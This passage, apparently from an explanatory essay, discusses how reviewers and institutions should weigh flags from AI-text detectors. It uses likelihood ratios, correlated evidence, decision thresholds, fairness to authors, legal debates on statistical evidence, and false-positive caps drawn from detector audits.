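In the table of face matches, no false match scored 0.90 or more, so the likelihood ratio would be 91.9% divided by zero. Taken literally, that ratio would mean that a single match proves the person was in the database, however unlikely that had seemed before. The laboratory's searches reused 401 faces. If each face counts as one independent case, the rule of three from the last section gives a false match rate of up to about 0.75%, so the test supports a ratio of at least 120, which is strong evidence but far from proof.

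The number of flags matters as well as the number of cases. Flater calculates that if a test flags only one case, and does so correctly, the true share of its flags that are correct could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. That range is the same whether the sample has a hundred cases or a million, because the other cases produced no flags to check.

Forensic scientists had to deal with the same problem in DNA evidence. When the technique was new, some experts told courts that false positives were impossible. In 2003 Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, argued that even a small chance of one can matter greatly. A laboratory can report a match between a suspect and a stain that he did not leave for two reasons. The suspect may share the stain's DNA profile by coincidence, with a probability *r* that is often less than one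 in a billion. Or the profiles may differ and the laboratory reports a match anyway, because someone swapped two tubes or contaminated a sample, with a probability *f*. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is

1 / (*r* + *f*(1 − *r*))

If *r* is one in a billion and *f* is one in a thousand, the ratio is about 1,000. Testing more of the genome would make *r* smaller but would not raise the ratio, because the chance of error limits it.

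The same ceiling applies to text detectors. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human texts in the test by Desai and colleagues, which supports a ratio of at least 3,100 for texts of that kind. But suppose the reviewer pastes the wrong story into the detector once in 500 times, a mistake the test doesn't measure. Most such mix-ups do no harm, because the wrong story usually passes too. If a fifth of the stories in her pile are machine-written, the mix-ups alone limit the ratio to about 2,500, even if the detector makes no errors. Including the detector's own possible errors lowers the ratio to 1,400.

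Forensic laboratories also have a standard way to set the ceiling from test data. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.bayeserror module*, part of a software library for evaluating evidence, implements a method that Vergeer and colleagues published in 2016. The method keeps a system's likelihood ratios if they fall between an empirical upper and lower bound, and replaces any more extreme value with the nearer bound. To set the bounds, it adds an imaginary misleading result to the test data and finds the priors and error penalties for which people would still make better decisions with the system than without it.

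For a simple flag, the upper bound on the likelihood ratio is roughly the true-positive rate multiplied by the number of human texts in the test. If a detector catches 26% of machine-written stories and flags none of 150 human ones, the upper bound is about 39. The stricter approach, which assumes the highest false-positive rate compatible with the test, gives 13. If a reviewer starts at a 20% probability that a story is machine-written, a flag raises it to 91% with the first ratio and 76% with the second. Neither ratio is the single correct one, but a reviewer who uses either won't treat a flag as proof just because the detector made no false accusations in 150 stories.

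### Using someone else's ratio

Most reviewers will take the ratio from a vendor or a published study. The statisticians Lund and Iyer (2022) object to this on principle in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*. They write about courts, where a forensic expert may report a likelihood ratio and invite jurors to multiply their own prior odds by it. They argue that Bayes' rule applies within one person's beliefs, so a juror should multiply her prior odds by *her own* likelihood ratio. The expert's ratio depends on choices of model and data that she may have no reason to share. She therefore has to treat the expert's statement as new evidence, and compare how likely the expert would be to make it if the defendant were the source with how likely if he were not.

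In their example, an expert reports that a sample of glass comes from a particular broken window. The juror knows nothing about how often such experts are right, except that they say "identified" more often when it is true than when it is false. If she treats every pair of rates that fits this as equally plausible, the average rates are 2/3 and 1/3, so the expert's firm conclusion has a ratio of only 2. Then she learns that in blind tests the expert said "identified" 95% of the time when the glass came from the window and 5% of the time when it did not. As the number of tests grows, her ratio approaches 19. By the same method, it would be about 10 after 20 tests of each kind and about 16 after 100 of each.

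The literal meaning of the expert's report makes no difference to this calculation. Lund and Iyer note that such a juror could work equally well with a number, a verbal category or arbitrary units, as long as she had test results for them. A reviewer can likewise treat "98% AI" on a detector's screen as a label and look it up in her test data. The argument also covers cases where two experts examine the same glass and report different ratios, whereas a juror who simply multiplies by the reported ratio has no rule for choosing which one to use.

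The objection drew several replies after Lund and Iyer first made it in 2017. Gittelson and colleagues agreed that decision-makers must assign their own ratio, but called the objection a straw man because, they said, nobody had claimed otherwise. Aitken and Nordgaard did defend the practice, calling the expert's ratio "an excellent method" of passing on information. In another reply, written with other colleagues, they used Good's work to argue that under reasonable assumptions the likelihood ratio is the only way to express the value of evidence. Lund and Iyer answer that this argument shows how a person must revise her own beliefs, not what an expert should tell her. They also quote explicit instructions for courts to multiply the odds by the expert's number. They say other passages encourage this only by omission, because they give the scientist the job of assigning the ratio and never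 mention the juror's own. Two of these other passages come from a 2020 paper that shares eight authors with the Gittelson reply.

Lund and Iyer are right about the logic, and Gittelson's group concedes this, but the dispute has a fairly simple practical answer for a detector. If the vendor publishes the counts behind its rates and describes the texts it tested, a reviewer can calculate her own ratio and reduce it if those texts differ from hers. If the vendor publishes only the ratio, or only a claim of 99% accuracy, she is in the same position as the juror before the blind tests, and a ratio near 2 is about all she can justify.

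Their view that probabilities are personal is harder to apply in an organisation. Two reviewers at the same magazine could reasonably derive different ratios from the same test, and then an author's chances would depend on who reviewed the submission. A magazine can avoid this by choosing one ratio for all reviewers and keeping the counts on record, so anyone who doubts the ratio can recalculate it.

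### Two detectors that make the same mistakes

Adding weights is correct only if the signals are independent once the truth is fixed. For two detectors, this means that a flag from one does not make a flag from the other more likely, either among human-written stories or among machine-written ones.

Independent signals can be much stronger evidence together than alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly raise the alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If one of them raises the alarm, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both do, and they are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI agrees with half of the doctor's false alarms, perhaps because both have seen the same shadow on the same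 X-ray, and nothing else changes, the chance after two alarms falls to about 9%.

Suppose the reviewer buys a second detector with the same rates as the first, 26% and 9%. If the two were independent, a flag from both would have a ratio of 2.9 times 2.9, or 8.3. In her test stories, both detectors flag the same 20% of the machine-written ones and the same 6% of the human ones, so the ratio for a double flag is 20 divided by 6, or 3.3.

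| Verdicts | Machine-written | Human | Ratio | Ratio if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20% | 6% | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Only one flags | 12% | 6% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Neither flags | 68% | 88% | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Once the first detector has flagged a story, the second also flags it in 77% of cases if a machine wrote it and 67% if a person did, so a second flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by only 1.15. If the reviewer starts at 20%, the first flag raises her estimate to 42% and the second raises it to 45%. Treating the detectors as independent would raise it to 68%. If she bought the second detector to confirm the first one's flags, she is unlikely to learn much from it. It is more informative when it disagrees, which lowers the combined likelihood ratio from 2.9 to 2.0.

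She needs only the two verdicts on each test story to do this. Measuring the overlap between a detector and her own judgment is harder, because she has to read the test stories and write down her opinion before she sees any flags. Suppose she does this and looks only at the stories that struck her as oddly smooth. If the detector flags 30% of the machine-written stories among them and 20% of the human ones, a flag on a smooth story has a ratio of 1.5. She has already raised her estimate to 20% because of the smoothness, so the flag should raise it to 27%, not 42%.

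Software that merges human and machine judgments often skips this measurement. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known method that counts how often a person gives each label to each kind of case, then combines those rates with a model's probabilities by Bayes' rule. The method assumes that the person's errors are independent of the model's output once the true label is known. The paper proves that when this assumption fails, the combined probabilities become miscalibrated, and that the miscalibration grows as the model approaches the best possible classifier. Such a model already uses most of the information the person can see, so adding the person's label counts that information twice.

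### The mathematics of overlap

*Correlation neglect* is economists' term for treating overlapping evidence as independent. In two papers, one group of researchers works out how much harm this does and how much weight overlapping signals should get. Amin and colleagues study estimates of a quantity, and Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study yes-or-no questions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*.

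Both models start with a pool of clues, which the papers call cues. The person and the AI each see some of the cues, and the overlap λ (lambda) is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. If the AI has ten cues and the person has five of them, λ is 0.5. In the yes-or-no version, each cue is a number that tends to be higher when the answer is yes, with normally distributed noise. The cues are independent given the answer. The person and the AI each add up the log-likelihood ratios of their own cues.

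Suppose the two are equally good. Each one's total then has an average of τ (tau) on the side of the right answer and a variance of 2τ. A variance of exactly twice the average is what correctly weighted evidence has in this model. If she adds the two totals, the average is 2τ. The variance is 2τ from her cues, 2τ from the AI's, and another 4τλ because they share some, which makes 4τ(1 + λ). Without overlap this is twice the average, and plain addition is right. With overlap the sum is too spread out, meaning that it reaches extreme values more often than the evidence justifies. To correct it she multiplies both totals by a weight *w*, which changes the average to 2*w*τ and the variance to 4*w*²τ(1 + λ). The variance has to be twice the average:

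4*w*²τ(1 + λ) = 4*w*τ, and therefore *w* = 1/(1 + λ)

At an overlap of 0.5 each signal gets two thirds of its normal weight. At an overlap of 1 each gets half, so that two copies of the same evidence count as one.

The general formula for signals of unequal strength can give one of them no weight. If the AI has twice as many cues as the person, including all of hers, then λ is 0.5, the AI gets a weight of 1, and she should ignore her own opinion. If the AI has only some of her cues and no others, it gets a weight of 0.

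Amin and colleagues also calculate how much an AI adds to what a person knows when the two share some cues. They measure information as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. If the AI is as precise as the person and half its cues are also hers, it adds only a third as much precision as an independent source would. It adds less than half, even though half its cues are new to her, because its output blends all its cues and she cannot fully separate the new ones from those she already had. An AI that listed its reasons could be more useful to her than one that gave the same verdict as a single score.

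Correlation neglect does not always lead to wrong answers. If the signals are equally good and the prior is even, a person who simply adds them up will favour the same answer as she would with the correct weights, but she will be too confident in it. That matters when she needs more than a bare majority of the evidence, as she would before accusing an author.

When the signals are unequal, ignoring their overlap can also change which answer she favours. Suppose a person who is right 76% of the time gets advice from a weaker AI that has 40% as many cues, all of which she already has. If she adds its verdict at full weight, she counts those cues twice and the others once, and her accuracy falls to about 75%. Kong and colleagues show that if someone ignores overlap but otherwise trusts the AI fully, a more capable AI can make her less accurate once the overlap exceeds one half. If she gives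 the AI only half its weight, that threshold rises to three quarters. Distrust can therefore partly compensate for double counting, and people in the experiment they analyse did underweight the AI heavily. But distrust is a crude remedy, because she would discount new evidence as much as evidence she already had.

The formulas depend on strong assumptions: that the person knows how good both signals are and how much they overlap, that every cue is equally informative, and that the AI passes on its full weight of evidence rather than just a yes or no. In appendices, Kong and colleagues relax the assumptions of equal cues and an even prior. Both papers also argue that λ stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI keeps drawing new cues at random from the same pool. A detector that starts using a new kind of evidence, such as a record of the author's keystrokes, would draw on a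 different pool and could overlap much less with what the person sees.

The formula fits the two detectors in the table fairly well. Setting the overlap to 0.76 reproduces the ratio of 3.3 for a double flag. With that overlap, the formula predicts a ratio of 0.79 when neither detector flags the story, close to the actual 0.77, but 1.6 when only one does, compared with the actual 2.0. Flags are cruder than the continuous evidence in the model, so counting the pairs of verdicts is better when the reviewer has enough test stories. The formula is more useful when there are too many detectors to count every combination of verdicts.

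For that situation, Wu proposes dividing the weight of each source in a group of *m* by 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the sources once the truth is fixed. He calls this a rule of thumb, exact only when the sources are fully independent or fully redundant. For two sources, it gives the weight that Kong and colleagues derive, with ρ in place of λ. The derivation above works for any number of equally good sources with the same overlap between each pair, so under those assumptions Wu's rule is exact at every level of overlap. Suppose the reviewer runs five detectors, each pair overlapping by 0.76, and all five flag the story. The combined ratio is about 3.7, while multiplying the five ratios would give 201. Adding more detectors of this kind would not raise the combined ratio much above 4.

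### Weights that nobody measured

Many working systems use weights that somebody chose by hand. Wu, who works at the software company Atlassian, describes one in which a language model reads the documents attached to a case one by one and picks a reason for the outcome from a fixed list. A document normally counts 1.0 if it is long enough and the model gave a grounded reason, 0.3 if it is long enough but the reason is missing, and nothing if the model reached no conclusion. The system reports a reason once that reason's total reaches 1.0. According to Wu, the developers set the weights and the threshold by hand and never fitted them to data.

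The weights rank the documents sensibly, but Wu proves that a points total puts cases in the same order as their probabilities only if the points are proportional to the difference between the weight of a report and the weight of its absence. He illustrates this with three kinds of source, which report a property in 55%, 75% and 95% of the cases that have it and in 35%, 25% and 5% of those that don't. On the logarithmic scale, the differences are in a ratio of about 1 to 2.7 to 7.2. Points of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0 would give the two weaker kinds equal weight, although the second should count nearly three times as much as the first.

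This leads to decisions that are hard to defend. The system acts on four reports from the weakest kind of source, which add up to 1.2 points, although their combined likelihood ratio is only 6. It doesn't act on three reports from the middle kind, which add up to 0.9 points, although their combined ratio is 27. Moving the limit can't fix this, because any limit low enough for the system to act on the three better reports would also make it act on the four weaker ones.

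An organisation that chooses a weight before it has any data can still check whether the weight is plausible, because every weight implies an error rate. If the magazine counts a flag as 10 decibans, it assumes that the detector flags machine-written stories ten times as often as human-written ones. If the detector catches 26% of machine-written stories, its false-positive rate would have to be 2.6%. The reviewer found 18 flags among 200 human-written stories, but a rate of 2.6% would produce about five.

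It is less clear how much harm hand-set weights do in practice. Wu never replaced them in the running system, and none of his experiments compares them with fitted ones. Only 33 cases in his evaluation use this scoring, too few to rank even the methods he did compare. He suggests using only existing records to test whether the system's conclusions are less often right in cases with many documents. He has not run this test, and he warns that some reasons may be more common in cases with long files, which could hide the effect or make it appear when it isn't there.

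## When a weak signal may settle a close case

Once the fiction reviewer has a weight for the flag, she can estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a story, but she still has to accept or reject it. How sure she needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Once she has decided how sure she needs to be, she can work out in advance for which stories a flag could change her decision. Because her flag is weak, it can do so only for stories that were already close.

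### What each mistake costs

Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, rejecting a story that a person wrote, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, accepting one that a machine wrote. If the probability of machine writing is *p*, rejecting the story has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and accepting it has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

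The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is one half if both mistakes are equally bad, two thirds if wrongly rejecting an author is twice as bad as publishing a machine's story, and nine tenths if it is nine times as bad. Expressed as odds, the threshold is c_FP divided by c_FN, which gives 1, 2 and 9 for these three cases.

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives the same rule for authorities that license drugs or approve mergers. He contrasts it with the usual standard in civil courts, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not and so ignores the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of an illness. Treatment would save her life if she is ill, and the harm it would do if she isn't is only a hundredth as large as that benefit. She should have the treatment, even if the only available test is worthless.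 Conversely, a regulator might be 80% sure that an activity is harmful, but a mistaken ban would do 100 times as much harm as a correct one would do good. Only evidence with a likelihood ratio above 25 would then justify a ban, so even a fairly strong ratio of 10 would not be enough.

Each action has its own threshold, so the same flag can justify one step and not another. A flag raises the reviewer's estimate from 20% to 42%, which is too low for a rejection even if wrongly rejecting a story is only as bad as wrongly accepting one. But she could also ask the author for notes or an early draft. If bothering an honest author is a third as bad as failing to ask a dishonest one, the threshold for asking is 25%, which her estimate exceeds only after the flag.

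### The decisive range

A flag multiplies the prior odds by 2.9 and a pass multiplies them by 0.81. The detector's output changes the right decision only if the first result lands above the threshold and the second below it, which means that

threshold odds / 2.9 < prior odds < threshold odds / 0.81

The priors between these limits form the decisive range, where the reviewer's decision should depend on the detector's result. If her prior is below this range, she should accept the story even if the detector flags it, and if her prior is above it, she should reject the story even if the detector passes it.

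| Threshold | Cost of a wrongful rejection, compared with a miss | Decisive range | Decisive range if the flag overlaps with her own suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | the same | 26% to 55% | 40% to 53% |
| Two thirds | twice as high | 41% to 71% | 57% to 70% |
| Nine tenths | nine times as high | 76% to 92% | 86% to 91% |

A prior of 20% is outside the range at all three thresholds, so the reviewer has no reason to run the detector if her only choice is to accept or reject. At a threshold of 90%, a flag can change the decision only if other evidence has already made machine writing at least 76% likely. The range extends further below the threshold than above it because a flag is stronger evidence than a pass.

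The last column covers stories she had already found oddly smooth. A flag on one of those has a ratio of only 1.5, so the range shrinks to less than half its width. Since that smoothness is often why she hesitated, she should use the narrower range for many of her close cases.

### The case for a weak tiebreaker

Suppose the magazine considers both mistakes equally bad. The reviewer has 200 stories that she thinks are each exactly 50% likely to be machine-written, and a machine did write 100 of them. If she tosses a coin for each story, she will get about 100 right. If she rejects the flagged stories and accepts the others, she will correctly reject 26 machine-written stories and correctly accept 91 human ones, for a total of 117 out of 200, or 58.5%.

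The advantage holds even when one kind of error is worse than the other. A true tie is any case whose probability lies exactly at the threshold, so that accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss. At every such tie, following the flag lowers the expected loss by 17% compared with flipping a coin, because the detector's two rates, 26% and 9%, are 17 percentage points apart. For stories that already struck her as smooth, the rates are 30% and 20%, so the reduction is only 10%. If both errors were equally bad, following the flag at a tie would make her right 55% of the time on those stories.

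Few institutions toss a coin to settle a tie. Kaplow notes that courts and others usually take no action, which here means accepting the story. At a true tie, accepting is as good as tossing a coin. Compared with accepting all 200 stories, following the flags rejects 26 that a machine wrote and 9 that people wrote.

A weak flag is more useful when two equally good stories compete for one slot. The reviewer must reject one of them anyway, so she only needs to know which is less likely to be machine-written, and she doesn't need to set a threshold. If each story starts with a 20% chance of being machine-written and the detector flags only one, the chances become 42% for the flagged story and 17% for the other. Choosing the unflagged story therefore carries a 17% risk of publishing machine writing, compared with 29% if she flipped a coin. The flag would help her choose even if both stories had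 started at 5%.

### An unexamined case is not a tie

Before a reviewer reads a story, the probability that it is machine-written is the base rate. If 5% of submissions are machine-written, a flag raises that probability to 13%, far below any threshold at which she would reject the story. She can easily mistake an unread story for a tie, because in both situations she can't say which way the decision should go.

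Comparing the flag with a coin toss is also misleading for these stories. At a base rate of 5%, following the flag is right far more often than tossing a coin, but less often than accepting every story.

To move a story from 5% to a true tie at 50%, the reviewer needs other evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 19, such as an invented quotation or an abrupt change of style. She can therefore reach a tie only by examining the story before she consults the flag. If she skips that examination because she expects the detector to break ties, she is applying it to a story that is still at 5%.

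Even when she feels torn after a careful reading, the chance that a machine wrote the story may not be 50%. Perhaps a machine wrote only 20% of the stories that leave her undecided. Following the flag would then be right 78% of the time, which is much better than a coin toss but slightly worse than accepting all of them, which would be right 80% of the time. She can check how often machines wrote such stories by writing down her estimates on stories of known origin, as she did to measure the overlap between the detector and her own judgment.

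### Who loses the ties

Unlike a coin, a detector doesn't treat every author alike. Suppose the 9% false-positive rate is an average across two groups of human authors. One author in ten writes in a style that the detector flags 72% of the time, and it flags the others only 2% of the time. If each author submits ten stories that end in a tie, everyone would lose about five with a coin. With the detector, most authors in the larger group would lose none, while those in the smaller group would lose about seven.

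Wrongful rejections fall from an average of five per author to fewer than one, but a tenth of the authors are worse off than they would be with a coin toss. If other magazines use the same detector, these authors lose the close decisions there too. An editor who learns that three magazines have flagged someone's work may also treat the flags as three separate pieces of evidence, even though they all reflect one quirk of style.

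Philosophers of law have made a similar complaint about criminal profiles. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) cites an argument by Di Bello and O'Neil that profile evidence unfairly raises the risk of false conviction for people who fit the profile. An author can fit a detector's profile without knowing it. Losing one slot to an equally good story does her little harm, but losing most close decisions for years could end her career. If the detector also flags stories she published before chatbots existed, a reviewer who knows this should give a new flag hardly any weight.

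### Looking further instead

The reviewer may have a third option besides the flag and a coin toss, such as asking for drafts and notes. Suppose this check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether a person or a machine wrote the story. If both possibilities are equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, her chance of a mistake is 50% with a coin, 41.5% with the flag and 10% with the check. The check is a better choice than the flag as long as its burden is less than about three tenths of the harm of a mistake. Once she has its result, the flag can't change her decision, because the check shifts the odds by a factor of 9 in either direction and the flag is too weak to reverse that.

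The flag can still help her decide which stories to check. If the detector flags a tied story, the probability of machine writing rises to 74%, so rejecting the story without a check would be a mistake 26% of the time. If the detector passes the story, the probability is still 45%, so accepting it without a check would be a mistake 45% of the time. If she has time to check only some of her tied stories, she should start with the unflagged ones. Among unread stories with a base rate of 5%, she should start with the flagged ones. A check that indicated machine writing would raise the probability to 58% for a flagged story but only to 28% for an unflagged one, so checking the unflagged stories could not change any decision at a threshold of one half. Checking 100 flagged stories would avoid about three mistakes, which may not be worth the effort.

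Kaplow analyses this choice for legal cases that an authority can drop early or investigate further. An investigation burdens innocent people too, since those it clears have still spent time and money on it. The time and money needed also vary, since one case may require an exhaustive search of a company's files and another only a single document. An authority may therefore be right to drop a case with stronger evidence and pursue one with weaker evidence, if the weaker one is easy to resolve.

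### Can statistics justify acting against one person?

So far the reviewer has acted whenever the probability was high enough, but many philosophers and lawyers think that a high probability is not always sufficient. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a well-known pair of cases in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily rely on the witness, but they typically will not hold the company liable on the basis of its market share alone, although the probability is the same. Ross, another philosopher, notes that psychologists have confirmed this reluctance in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

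Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact it is used to prove. If a witness says a cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain her testimony. A company's share of the cabs in town has no such connection to the accident. In another of her examples, two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. The first man is 95% likely to be the killer, but if a jury convicts him of murder on that ground, a true verdict is "just luck". Thomson thinks a just verdict needs evidence that would guarantee its truth, and that the jury must be surer it has such evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

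Enoch and colleagues propose a different test, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket who hasn't seen the result doesn't know that it has lost, because she would believe it had lost even if it had won. Someone who reads the winning numbers in a newspaper does know, even if a misprint is just as likely to make her wrong. Similarly, if another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably have given different testimony, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses.

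On both accounts, the base rate is the suspect kind of evidence. If 60% of submissions were machine-written and the threshold for rejection were one half, the base rate would be above the decisive range, and the reviewer would reject every unread story, flagged or not. That would be like holding Blue Bus liable on the basis of its market share alone.

A flag is more like the witness, because the words the machine chose set off the detector. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi distinguish such diagnostic evidence from predictive evidence, such as a person's profile, and observe that people feel less uneasy about relying on diagnostic evidence. A flag is also sensitive on average, because the detector would have passed a human-written story with a probability of 91%. The fair comparison is with the story that a person would have written instead.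 The detector would have flagged these exact words whoever wrote them, but a witness would also have given the same testimony if a green cab had somehow looked red to her.

But for authors whose own style sets off the detector 72% of the time, the flag is not sensitive. It would probably have appeared even if they had written every word, so it works much more like a profile. The flag does even worse on another test, safety, which roughly requires that a belief could not easily have been false. At an even prior, a rejection based on a flag is wrong 26% of the time. Michael Pardo argues that safety is what matters in law, while Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend sensitivity against him and doubt that safety has much value there.

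Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, object that neither Thomson's test nor sensitivity helps a judge who doesn't yet know the truth. If the witness was mistaken, her testimony had no causal connection to a red cab, so the judge would have to know whether she was right before deciding what kind of evidence she gave. They prefer the philosopher Martin Smith's proposal that evidence supports a claim if finding that evidence would need more explanation when the claim is false than when it is true. A video of a prisoner attacking a guard meets this test, because if she is innocent, something must have gone wrong, such as tampering. The fact that 99 of 100 prisoners took part in an attack doesn't meet it, because no special explanation is needed if she is the one who didn't.

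They conclude that software can produce either kind of evidence. They regard scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as bare statistics, but argue that a match from the DNA software TrueAllele may count as evidence about the individual. A text detector examines a trace, as the DNA software does, but a detector that flags 9% of human texts is wrong so often that a false flag hardly needs explaining. A detector that flags only one human text in 10,000 would come closer to providing Smith's kind of support.

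Di Bello and colleagues (2026) question whether the likelihood ratio is known in a particular case. Suppose people with a burglary conviction commit 80% of the burglaries in an area but make up 1% of its population. A conviction then seems to have a likelihood ratio of 80. They argue that this ratio applies to whether someone has committed *some* burglary, and that the ratio for a particular burglary is unknown. Quite different people may commit daytime break-ins with sophisticated lock-picking, for example. They argue that the ratio for a witness's testimony is also unknown when nobody knows the distance or the lighting, and they reject averaging over the possibilities. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) likewise distinguishes a program's average performance from any guarantee about an individual case.

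The detector's 26% and 9% are averages of this sort, taken over many prompts, models and authors. But a ban on averaging would rule out almost every measured error rate, because no test matches a case in all respects. The reviewer also still has to decide about the story, and ignoring the flag amounts to giving it a ratio of 1, which has even less support than 2.9. The argument is more convincing against an editor who holds an author's earlier flags against her new story, because those flags, like a burglar's record, concern what she may have done on other occasions.

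The strongest reply to the whole objection comes from Enoch and colleagues themselves. They ask which of two legal systems a parent would choose for her children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge, a charge they return to in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. The objection doesn't support tossing a coin either. Thomson argues that if a puzzled jury convicts on a coin toss, the verdict is unjust even if the defendant is guilty.

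Enoch and colleagues still think courts have a reason to distrust statistics, because people should have an incentive to obey the law. If 98% of the people at a stadium got in without paying and a court convicts on that basis, a visitor gains nothing by buying a ticket. By this standard, a weak flag is modestly better than a coin or the base rate, which give an honest author no advantage. In tied cases, the flag leads the reviewer to reject 26% of machine-written stories and 9% of human ones, so an honest author has a somewhat better chance. But an author whom the detector flags whatever she does gains nothing by being honest.

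Kaplow shows that base rates don't matter when a rule is meant to influence behaviour. The rule's merit depends on how many harmful acts it deters, how many harmless ones it discourages, and the value of each. A penalty for flagged stories would then make sense if raising everyone's risk of rejection equally did less than 2.9 times as much harm by driving honest authors away as it did good by deterring the others. A magazine is unlikely to know how large either effect would be.

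How far the objection applies also depends on what the decision means for the person. Enoch and colleagues point out that using statistics to allocate resources or take precautions often raises no suspicion, and suggest that blaming someone may be different. When the reviewer has two equally good stories and picks the unflagged one, she is allocating a slot and need not believe anything bad about the other author. If she tells that author that she rejected the story because a machine wrote it, she is making an accusation, and at a prior of 20% that accusation is more likely false than true, even given the flag.

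## Rules that limit what a signal may do

The fiction reviewer can work out how much a flag should change her judgment of a story. A magazine with ten reviewers, or a conference with a thousand papers, can't count on everyone doing that calculation every time, so it writes a rule. Some rules limit how often the detector may flag innocent people. Others limit what staff may do to someone whose work is flagged, or require further evidence before staff act. These rules can sound much alike in a policy document, but they have very different effects on how much a flag counts.

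### A cap on false alarms

Jabarian and Imas suggest starting with the highest false-positive rate the institution can tolerate, which they call a policy cap. The institution sets each detector's cutoff so that the detector flags no more than that share of a collection of texts known to be written by humans. The institution then compares the detectors by how much machine writing they miss.

Comparing detectors at the same cutoff wouldn't be fair, because their scores are not on a common scale. Even one detector's scores can mean different things in different genres. When Jabarian and Imas looked for the cutoff with the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates, Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. This method also gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of misses, though most schools would consider the false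 alarms worse.

Their audit used 1,992 human passages written before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, product and restaurant reviews, and résumés. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The audit tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that each detector missed. Each range runs from the detector's lowest miss rate for any one language model to its highest.

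| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0–2.1% | 7–51% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 1–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

GPTZero is useless under a 0.5% cap on the share of human passages wrongly flagged, but very good under a 1% cap. It wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human passages, about 14 of them, at every cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9, presumably because it gives nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. The rate fell below 0.71% only when the cutoff was so high that the detector flagged nothing. A university that chose a 0.5% cap because it sounded cautious would reject a detector that a university with a 1% cap would gladly accept.

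The audit had too few human passages to test the tightest cap, 0.01%. One false flag among 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%, which is what Jabarian and Imas report for Pangram under that cap. The problem with the looser caps is milder. The audit used the same passages to set the cutoffs and count the errors, so a detector that only just meets a 1% cap on those passages has roughly an even chance of exceeding it on new ones. An institution with 2,000 human texts that wants to be 95% confident of keeping its false-flag rate below 1% would need a cutoff that flags at most 12 of them, even though 20 flags would be 1%.

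A cap on the false positive rate also doesn't limit how many machine-written texts a detector misses. When Jabarian and Imas ran the machine-written texts through a humanizer called StealthGPT, Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre, but GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. The researchers expect an arms race between detectors and such tools, and recommend regular public audits, similar to the stress tests regulators impose on banks.

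### What the cap leaves open

Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes the policy cap as an institution's "maximum acceptable rate of false accusations". Readers could easily mistake this for the share of accusations that are false, which the cap does not limit.

Suppose a university lets its detector flag at most 1% of human-written essays, the detector catches 80% of machine-written essays, and 2% of essays are machine-written. Out of 10,000 essays, 200 are machine-written, and the detector flags 160 of them. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 human-written ones. The university has kept to its cap, but 38% of the flags are wrong. If only 0.5% of essays were machine-written, 71% of the flags would be wrong.

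A university that wants to limit the share of wrong flags can calculate the cap it needs:

cap = true-positive rate × prior odds / threshold odds

The threshold odds depend on how much harm each of the two mistakes does, as in the last section. If the university wants a flag to mean at least a 90% chance of machine writing, the threshold odds are 9. With a base rate of 2%, the cap has to be 0.8 × (1/49) / 9, or about 0.18%. With a base rate of 20%, it could be as high as 2.2%. A fixed cap of 1% is therefore too loose for a course with a 2% base rate and stricter than necessary for one with a 20% base rate.

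There are still good reasons to keep the cap fixed. The university rarely knows the base rate, and a fixed cap gives an honest student the same protection however many of her classmates cheat. But the cap applies to each essay separately, so an honest student who hands in 40 essays over her degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag under a 1% cap, if the errors are independent. If the errors depend on writing style instead, most students will never get a false flag and a few will get several.

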